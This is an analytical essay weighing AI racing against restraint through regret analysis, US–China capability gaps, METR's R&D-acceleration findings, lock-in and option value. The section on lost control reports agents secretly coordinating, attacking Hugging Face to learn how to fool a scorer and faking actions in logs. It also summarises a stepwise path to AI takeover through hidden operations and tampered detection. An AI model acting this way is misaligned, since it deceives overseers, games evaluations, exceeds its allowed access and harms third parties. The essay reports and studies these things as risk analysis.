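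A country that races in 44% of its laboratories exposes everyone to whatever escapes from them, whereas a doctor who chooses wrongly for half the patients harms only that half. Pacing can only work by making AI development safer, and a policy halfway between racing and holding back doesn't guarantee that.

### Options that nobody would choose

More strangely, adding an option that minimax regret would never recommend can change how it ranks the others. When the choice is between racing and restraint alone, restraint is ahead because its largest regret is 70, compared with 90 for racing. A third option could be a program that puts all of a country's effort into surviving a rival's runaway AI. It has a payoff of 95 if AI is uncontrollable and the rival exploits restraint, and 0 in every other case. The program's largest regret is 100, so minimax regret would not recommend it. But because the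 country could now have avoided that disaster, racing and restraint each have a regret of 95 when it happens, and they tie.

Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding or removing one option shouldn't change how the others compare. They have known about it since Savage's 1951 paper. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player, Ida, minimizes regret and is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. Expected value and maximin never violate this condition.

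*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker condition that is compatible with minimax regret. Under it, new options can't change the choice among the old ones as long as, in every case, one of the old options is still best. The survival program doesn't meet that requirement, because when AI is uncontrollable and the rival exploits restraint, it yields 95 while racing and restraint both yield 0.

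The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this dependence a serious flaw in 1954, but Manski doesn't think it justifies rejecting the rule. If only one option minimizes maximum regret, no other available option dominates it, however long the list. The dependence also makes some sense given what regret means. If a survival program could have saved the country, failing to adopt it was a serious mistake, and it would be strange to leave that out of a measure of mistakes.

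Still, the dependence lets people influence the result by proposing options. Suppose someone adds an enforceable global halt worth 90 in every case. Its largest regret is 10, compared with 90 for both racing and restraint, so it wins. But no country can choose a global halt by itself, because other countries have to agree. It can only choose to seek one, and the payoff then depends on what it does if the talks fail. A government using minimax regret should therefore list only policies it could carry out alone.

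The verdict also depends on which cases the table includes. Manski points out that decision theory assumes people can name everything that might happen, and doesn't deal with possibilities they haven't thought of. The four-case table leaves out an unknown number of cases, including a war provoked by the race itself, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count among the main dangers of racing. Adding a row for such a war could increase the regret of racing.

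### Policies that help either way

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for policies that don't depend on resolving this uncertainty. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of AI risk lack a sound basis. There is no record of similar events from which to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, as car insurers do with past accidents, and no precise model from which to calculate it, as poker players do with the rules of the game. Forecasts are therefore personal judgments, often orders of magnitude apart. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the effects of each policy are also uncertain, sometimes to the point that it's unclear whether the policy would help or harm.

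"AI as Normal Technology" argues that compromise doesn't solve the problem. Containing a superintelligence might require a few people to control AI very tightly, but that would worsen the dangers the paper considers more serious, such as monopoly and the abuse of power. Spreading AI widely would reduce those dangers but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. The paper instead favors policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

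Narayanan and Kapoor mainly propose resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They call many of these measures "no regret" policies, including a stronger free press, more technical expertise in government, research on AI risks, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They don't apply that label to everything they recommend. They admit that promoting competition and releasing open models would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

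In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) use computer security as an example. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, including worms that spread through networks and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their software and testing it automatically, often with the same tools that attackers used. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a time, but they think this approach was still a better model than trying to prevent dangerous AI from becoming available, which they expect would gain a few months at most. They don't rule out precautionary restrictions, but think these need a stronger justification when less restrictive measures could address the danger.

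By November 2026 the two were taking rapid progress more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. They want many defenses, with alignment as only one of them, and consider resilience the most neglected.

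This is good advice for any government, but it doesn't settle how fast to build AI. A country can use early warning systems whether it races or holds back. Even if they improve the outcome in every case, the country still has to choose between the two policies.

Resilience can change that choice, in a direction its supporters might not want, because it can reduce one option's largest regret more than the other's. Suppose better defenses limited the damage from AI that escaped control, raising racing's payoff from 0 to 30 when AI was uncontrollable and the rival held back. Racing's largest regret would fall from 90 to 60, below restraint's 70, and minimax regret would favor racing. If defenses also made the country harder to dominate, raising the payoff of a rival's victory from 30 to 50, restraint's largest regret would fall to 50 and the rule would favor restraint again.

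The main objection is that resilience may not cover the worst losses. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to absorb a shock and keep its basic function and structure. The networks that worms attacked recovered because people were still there to repair them and the worms weren't trying to stop them. A superintelligence that nobody could switch off might prevent any recovery, and so might a dictatorship that used AI to find and remove its opponents. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true, and considers progress on alignment and governance extremely urgent.

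Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience includes preventing harm as well as repairing it. Better security might have stopped the OpenAI agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and it could slow a more capable swarm. They also reject the idea that a superintelligence could suddenly become powerful enough to make all such defenses irrelevant. That is a disagreement about how AI will develop, and a preference for robust policies can't settle it. In 2025 they advised governments to be ready to change course if AI took a different path from the one they expected. This advice works only if governments notice the change in time, and people who fear a sudden loss of control doubt that they would.

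## Whether either loss could be undone

People on each side of the dispute think the loss they fear would leave a government unable to change course. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that nobody could remove. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the military to build AI into a range of its systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

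The comparison depends heavily on how long each loss lasts. In the four-case table, the regret from wrongly restraining fell from 70 to 25 when the rival's dominance lasted only a decade. The regret from wrongly racing would likewise fall from 90 to 30 if people regained control after a disaster and that outcome were worth 60 instead of 0.

### How quickly followers catch up

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI competition between the United States and China has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended when astronauts landed on the Moon. A country that reaches a new AI capability second still has it, and both countries then go on to the next one. Arbel and Tokson think a leader could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted.

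AI knowledge also spreads quickly. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, but competitors could now see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its followers too.

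Followers can also learn from a leader's products through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) did this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation brings a follower closer but does little to help it overtake the leader, because it has to wait for the leader to build something worth copying. Parrack warns that theft could close the gap overnight.

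Most of these examples show an American lead shrinking, whereas wrongly holding back would give China the lead. But knowledge should leak from China to the United States too. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer the techniques behind it. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their models, though they might stop if they were ahead.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Both are hard to copy because they depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that engineers learn by practice. AI models are much easier to copy than the chips they run on, so the most durable part of the American lead is probably its nine-to-one advantage in computing power. A pause in research would not remove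 that advantage.

### The gap in months

Mozilla estimates that China's open-weight models are four months behind the best American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to as much as nine months, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The two figures are compatible because Mozilla was estimating the gap as it stood.

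Other estimates compare test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state-run newspaper, but its figure is close to the 2.7% in the Stanford report.

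A shrinking gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean that China is catching up. If two countries improve along the same path, one always six months behind the other, the gap between their scores on a test with a maximum of 100 will shrink as both approach 100, even though the lag is still six months.

*Invented test scores for a follower that always trails by six months*

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
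|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 75 | 85 | 91 | 94 |
| **Follower** | 60 | 75 | 85 | 91 |
| **Gap in points** | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The gap falls from 15 points to 3 even though the follower is still just as far behind in time. Scores bunch together near the top of any test, so the estimates in months are more useful here. Both kinds of estimate miss unreleased models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than anything the public can use. Nobody outside the companies knows how the best American and Chinese systems compare.

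Access to chips could change the gap considerably. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, but on November 19, 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licenses for many such arrangements. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Such a delay would put it further behind.

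Shortages also push Chinese companies to do more with fewer chips. Bloomberg Intelligence describes their approach as leaner than the American one, though possibly with weaker performance, and says it is too early to know which will work better. China also doesn't depend on any one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China, so a setback at Moonshot alone would matter less than it seems.

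A country with a lead of four to nine months could well lose it by stopping on its own for a year. Judging by the same figures, it could win the lead back after a year or two of hard work. But those figures come from a period when people did most of the research, and advocates of racing expect a lead to last much longer once AI does the research.

### When AI does the research

Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement is one way a lead might last. The best evidence on how far such self-improvement has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

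*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

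The figure of two is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

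Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

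Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the rate of progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of better AI, along with more computing power. If algorithms alone are responsible for the doubling, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally,

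*speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)*

With computing power unchanged, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labor (2²), and tripling it takes nine times (3²). Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that this boost is now about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days of work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

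A company with that kind of help could pull away from rivals that lack it. Whether its lead lasts depends on how soon they get the same help. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. If the other country's pace also doubles when its AI reaches the same level six months later, it will stay six months behind. If a shortage of chips holds it to the old pace for another six months, it will be nine months behind once its pace doubles. If its pace never doubles, it will fall behind each year by another year's worth of progress at the old pace.

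A lead in AI can be permanent only if the follower permanently lacks something it needs. The United States can try to deny China chips, but China would find it much harder to deny them to the United States. A Chinese lead would therefore be harder to make permanent than an American one, at least until China can make advanced chips in large numbers. This strengthens the case for American restraint, because the main risk of restraint is that China takes the lead.

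Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, doubt that self-improvement would produce runaway growth. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow growth eventually. In November, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the likely bottlenecks. METR also studied only one company, and its assessment lacks the same measurements from Chinese developers, which we would need to know whether the gap between the countries is widening.

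### From a lead to lasting rule

People often treat different kinds of lead as if they were the same. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind economically, militarily, scientifically and educationally. Some of these losses would last longer than others.

A commercial lead in AI is unusually easy to lose. Customers switch when another model is cheaper or better, and Arbel and Tokson see little of the network effect that keeps people on social media because their friends are there. The top companies change places on performance rankings almost monthly. If American companies lost customers during a pause, they could compete for them again later.

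A decisive strategic advantage is much harder to reverse but also much harder to get. To be decisive, a Chinese lead would have to give China power over a country with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralize such weapons, because many of the systems that control them aren't networked and would be hard to disrupt with a cyberattack. They make this point about China's arsenal, but say the same of America's and Russia's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have similar doubts about domination. The United States didn't turn its brief nuclear monopoly into permanent rule over the Soviet Union.

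None of this would reassure someone who expects superintelligence to find a way around any defense. Arbel and Tokson themselves say its strategic advantages could be enormous, and that humans might be unable to conceive of or counter its capabilities. A missile submarine deters an attacker only as long as the attacker can't find it. We have no evidence about what a superintelligence could find, so we can't be sure whether nuclear deterrence would survive one.

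A country that gained power over all its rivals might be able to keep it forever. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most careful case for this. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values or goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

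Human institutions don't last that long, partly because rulers die, their successors want different things, and officials reinterpret or disobey orders. A digital system can avoid these problems. It can store its goals in many places and compare the copies to correct errors, as computers already do with ordinary files. A government could consult a stored AI with an exact record of what its founders wanted, and use other AI systems in place of soldiers and officials who might rebel. If no outside power were strong enough to overthrow that government, very little could change it.

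The argument is that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely, and lock-in depends on several conditions. The government must face no serious rival, so it needs a decisive strategic advantage or an agreement among the major powers. It must also have AI that reliably does what the founders intended, since badly aligned AI might pursue something else. The permanent dictatorship that advocates of racing fear is therefore possible only if somebody solves alignment, perhaps while racing.

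Lock-in could preserve almost any goals, including those of an American president who used obedient AI to stay in power. A Chinese government could also lock in its rule at home without being able to dominate other countries. That would be a terrible loss for the people of China, but American restraint would be a cause of it only if Chinese leaders couldn't have done the same while America raced. A country that is behind in AI can still automate its police.

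A locked-in government might still change if its rulers wanted it to, because people who control an obedient AI can give it new orders. A later leader could relax the system or dismantle it, unless the founders had instructed the AI to ignore later leaders or one ruler had found a way to live indefinitely. In either case, the dictatorship could be as permanent as extinction, but it would first have to get through several stages, and rivals could interrupt it at each one.

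### A loss of control that people reversed

Developers have already lost control of AI on a small scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Parrack lists several incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity.

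Investigators know most about the attack on Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve in the intended way.

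Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found they could leave each other messages in a software store they all used, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some took charge and assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them, so they tried to learn how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for clues. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that made this check, so they could have had a perfect score by handing in the answers.

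People regained control of the agents. On July 12 a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because an external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A few of those assumed the loss of access was a technical fault and waited for it to pass.

An earlier attempt at containment had worked less well. On July 4 agents caused an outage in the same software store. OpenAI paused several tests and replaced the store with a clean copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day new agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI has also said the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13, a period the investigators didn't cover.

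Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked actions in about 7% of the records they examined, appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the company's staff, but the staff would have relied on the same records. The researchers had too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyze it. One of the models that took part in the attack did the analysis, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it misled them.

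The attack is strong evidence that agents will cooperate against their developers' wishes on a large scale without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence that they would try to take power, since these agents were trying to score well on a test. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training produced the behavior.

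### How recovery could fail

Several things made recovery possible in July. The agents ran on computers that people controlled, and someone outside OpenAI could detect and block the attack. The agents hadn't tried very hard to hide from humans, and neither company needed the agents in order to keep operating.

Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes how a loss of control could become permanent. Agents inside an AI company could set up an operation that kept running without the company's knowledge. They could then tamper with the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models as the company built them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control both the company and the development of later AI. If governments and armies depended on that AI by then, the agents could take power from them too.

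In August 2026, Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be able to carry out the first step, a hidden operation, within six months. The attack felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with incidents six months earlier in which single agents altered tests or looked up answers. The attack might also be the last clear warning, since later agents could hide better and companies could cover up what they found.

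"More than halfway" is an impression, and it is hard to know what scale would measure it. The agents in July had come far in cooperation and skill but had hardly moved toward wanting to stay in control. Agents that can set up a hidden operation may not choose to, and each later step requires people to miss something or keep trusting systems they have reasons to doubt.

Unplugging the computers, a common suggestion, works if people know which ones to unplug and can manage without them. A swarm of AIs that spread across the internet might be like a very persistent computer virus. It would be expensive to remove, but people could still recover as long as they controlled most of the world's chips and could keep making new ones. Systems that ran banks, hospitals and armies would be much harder to switch off, even if everyone agreed that they were dangerous. People might never get the chance to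 switch off a superintelligence.

People were able to document all 44 of METR's incidents, but nobody would be able to add a permanent loss of control to the list. A long record of recoveries shows that many failures are recoverable, but it can't rule out that an unrecoverable one will happen soon.

### Which loss is more likely to be final

A rival's ordinary lead in AI is recoverable, and so is an ordinary AI incident such as a hacked website. The extreme version of each loss, a world dictatorship or a runaway superintelligence, is probably permanent. Comparing the mild version of one loss with the extreme version of the other would be unfair. It is more useful to compare how each loss might go from recoverable to permanent.

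For losing the race to be irreversible, a rival's lead would have to survive copying, theft and competition for chips, and then give the rival power over countries with nuclear weapons. The rival would also have to make that power permanent with AI that obeys it. Other countries would have strong reasons to respond, and time to do so during at least the early stages. So far, followers have usually caught up within months, which suggests that most leads would never give a rival that kind of power.

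A loss of control can begin at any company that builds capable enough AI, even one without a lasting lead. A superintelligence may already be able to stop people from correcting it when they first notice the problem. People can probably recover from losing control of a weaker system, but such incidents have quickly become larger and better coordinated. In a slow takeover of the kind Cotra describes, each new generation of AI could also make recovery harder.

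On this evidence, losing control of very advanced AI seems more likely to be permanent than losing a lead to a rival. That would change if self-improvement turned a few months' lead into overwhelming power before anyone could copy the leading system. METR's finding makes that more likely than it seemed a year ago. But the same acceleration would also give developers less time to notice that they were losing control of a system, so it would make both losses harder to reverse.

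The evidence is weakest on what a superintelligence could do, which matters most to whether either loss could be undone. Nobody has observed one, so nobody knows whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent or whether people could contain it if it had the wrong goals. The July incident involved agents that were far from superintelligent, and past leads in AI involved systems that couldn't do most of the research themselves. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can reasonably regard both losses as recoverable, and would then have much less reason to race or to stop.

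### The risk that racing adds

Whether a loss can be undone affects how bad it is, but a government also needs to know how likely it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers mentioned earlier. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

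The median answer was 5% when the question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. The second possibility is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The two questions went to different groups of people, but the inconsistency suggests that nobody should rely heavily on the exact figures. The respondents also answered well before the Hugging Face attack and METR's report on Anthropic.

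Even with a perfect survey of this kind, a government couldn't tell whether to race. The choice depends on how much racing adds to the risk from AI, and the survey would measure only the total. For example, if experts who all expect a race estimate the chance of a permanent loss of control, their answers don't show what that chance would be without a race.

*Three invented experts*

| | Risk with racing (the survey answer) | Risk with restraint | Risk that racing adds |
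|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| **Ben** | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| **Carla** | 50% | 49% | 1 point |

Ada and Ben give the same answer, but Ada's estimate of the risk added by racing is eight times Ben's. Carla is five times as worried as Ada but has much less reason to oppose racing. She might think that alignment is too hard for a delay to help, or that China will carry on and make the same mistakes. The risk of holding back has to include the risk from whatever the rival does.

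The case for racing needs the same correction. A government should ask how much restraint adds to the chance that a rival gains lasting dominance, since a rival might also win a race. On the payoffs used earlier, a loss of control costs 100 and a rival's dominance costs 70, compared with a successful race. If we ignore the cost of delay, restraint is the better choice when

*100 × (risk of losing control added by racing) > 70 × (risk of a rival's dominance added by restraint)*

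Ada should favor restraint unless restraint raises the chance of the rival's dominance by more than about 11 percentage points (8 / 0.7). For Ben and Carla, an increase of about 1.5 points would be enough to favor racing.

Very few people have published estimates of how much racing adds to the risk. The forum writer whose simulation appeared earlier personally estimated the risk at roughly 60% with a race and 45% without. That difference of 15 percentage points would justify restraint unless holding back made the rival's dominance at least 21 points more likely. But the writer thought a typical reader would see almost no difference in risk between the two policies. That disagreement matters more to the choice than whether the total risk is 10% or 50%.

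The Hugging Face attack offers a little evidence about whether more time would have helped. OpenAI began a security investigation on July 5 and approved new experiments two days later. With more time, it might have found and closed the other ways for agents to communicate. It might also have noticed that many of the tasks were impossible. But its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, so a few more weeks of checks might have prevented this attack without changing what the agents were inclined to do. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to haste.

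## Whether waiting keeps the choice open

A government that can't tell whether it could control advanced AI might hold back until it knows more. If it then learns that AI is safe, it can still go ahead, whereas a government that builds dangerous AI may not get a second chance. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". It is a good argument for restraint only if people learn something useful while they wait and still have the choice afterward.

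### Learning before an irreversible step

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) developed the idea for decisions about land, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now, or leave it alone and decide later. Flooding the valley is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. In a conventional analysis, the government replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and builds the dam if the averages favor it. This undervalues leaving the valley alone, because a government that waits can choose after it learns what the valley is worth.

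Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for the difference, which in words is

*option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing before learning*

The value of learning more before choosing can't be negative, because people who learn nothing useful can still do what they would have done anyway. It doesn't depend on disliking risk. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to a company that is considering building a factory but doesn't know whether the price of its product will rise or fall. If the company builds now, it gives up the chance to see next year's price first, so it may do better to postpone even a factory that it expects to be profitable.

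AI can be treated in the same way. Suppose that launching an advanced system now yields 100 if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.7, and 0 if it isn't. Launching now is worth 70 on average. Waiting reveals whether the system is safe but costs a tenth of any outcome. If the system is safe, the country launches it late and gets 90. If it is dangerous, the country withholds it and gets 36, which is nine-tenths of the 40 that a world without such AI is worth in this example. Waiting is therefore worth

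*0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 36 = 73.8*

Launching now would have looked better on a simple average. A country that waited without learning anything would launch anyway and get 63 (0.9 × 70). Learning adds 10.8 to that, which is the option value. The delay itself reduces the payoff by 7, so waiting leaves the country 3.8 better off than launching now. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who waits, here 10.8, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting, here 3.8.

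The 40 is less generous to waiting than the 60 used earlier for a world without superintelligence. With 60, waiting would be worth 79.2.

Even a small risk that a rival launches first can cancel the 3.8 gained by waiting. Suppose the country is left with 30 if the rival launches during the wait. If *p* is the chance of this, waiting is worth 73.8 − 43.8*p*, which is less than 70 once *p* is above about 9%. The country would then have a reason for pre-emption, which means acting early only because a rival might act first.

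This threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the AI is. If it had an even chance of being safe, launching now would be worth 50 and waiting 63, and waiting would be better until the chance of a rival striking first reached about 39%. So when a rival is close, people who think AI is probably safe can justify very little waiting, much less than people with serious doubts can.

The example also assumes that waiting always reveals the danger. If waiting revealed it only half the time, the country would sometimes wait and then launch a dangerous system anyway. Waiting would then be worth 68.4, less than launching at once, even with no rival. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if it reveals the danger at least 65% of the time.

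Irreversible losses can count against waiting too. According to an OECD discussion of option value, both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. A country that waits may not get its lead back, and people who die during the wait can't benefit from medicines that arrive afterward.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his case for a short wait on the deaths that would occur in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He compares building it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but each day without surgery also carries a small risk of death, and these risks add up.

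His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

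*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The general condition is

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)*

where *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of life before and after. If life became twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and didn't improve them, it would be 33%.

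The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one in the near future. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future by 3% a year. For them, their remaining years are worth about 18 present-day years without superintelligence and 33 with it. If quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44%, which is still very high.

In practice people can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. If the initial risk is *p₀* and research reduces it by the same proportion each year, the best delay is

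*t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

where *r* is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 if research cuts the risk by 10% a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise, people should wait until another year of research would save less expected life than a year of ordinary deaths would cost. These are some of the delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

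*Best delay before launch*

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk justifies a longer wait. Delays are longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because very fast research soon finishes most of the work, and very slow research achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. With no safety progress at all, the best choice is to launch immediately even at an 80% risk, because that is still below the 97% threshold.

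The formula also implies that the risk people should accept on the best launch date doesn't depend on the initial risk. It is (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*), or about 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. A world that started with a 50% risk would wait nine years and then launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Many people would reject that gamble even if it increased their life expectancy. Bostrom allows for some of this reluctance by valuing each additional year of life slightly less than the one before, which makes the best delays somewhat longer.

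### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use its help. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, which cuts it by about half over the 16 months. Progress slows over time because researchers solve the easier problems first.

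In one scenario, AGI is already available and launching it now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The best plan is to pause for 16 months, until the risk falls to about 10%, and then launch. In another, AGI is five years away and safety research progresses at 5% a year until then. If people could speed up AGI's arrival as much as they liked, the best plan at the same initial risk would be to skip the five years and then pause for 16 months, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

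These versions don't involve option value, because people know the risk from the start and only wait for it to fall. In a later version, people start out considering seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, and learn more by running tests that dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk rises slightly. Because tests can justify either more or less waiting, Bostrom concludes that people should plan how to respond to the results rather than fix a launch date.

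These models often favor speed, but they give a country little reason to race. They measure the lifespans of everyone alive, regardless of who launches first. If a Chinese superintelligence cured aging and Americans received the treatment, the models would count that as a success. The case for beating China needs a separate argument about what China would do if it won.

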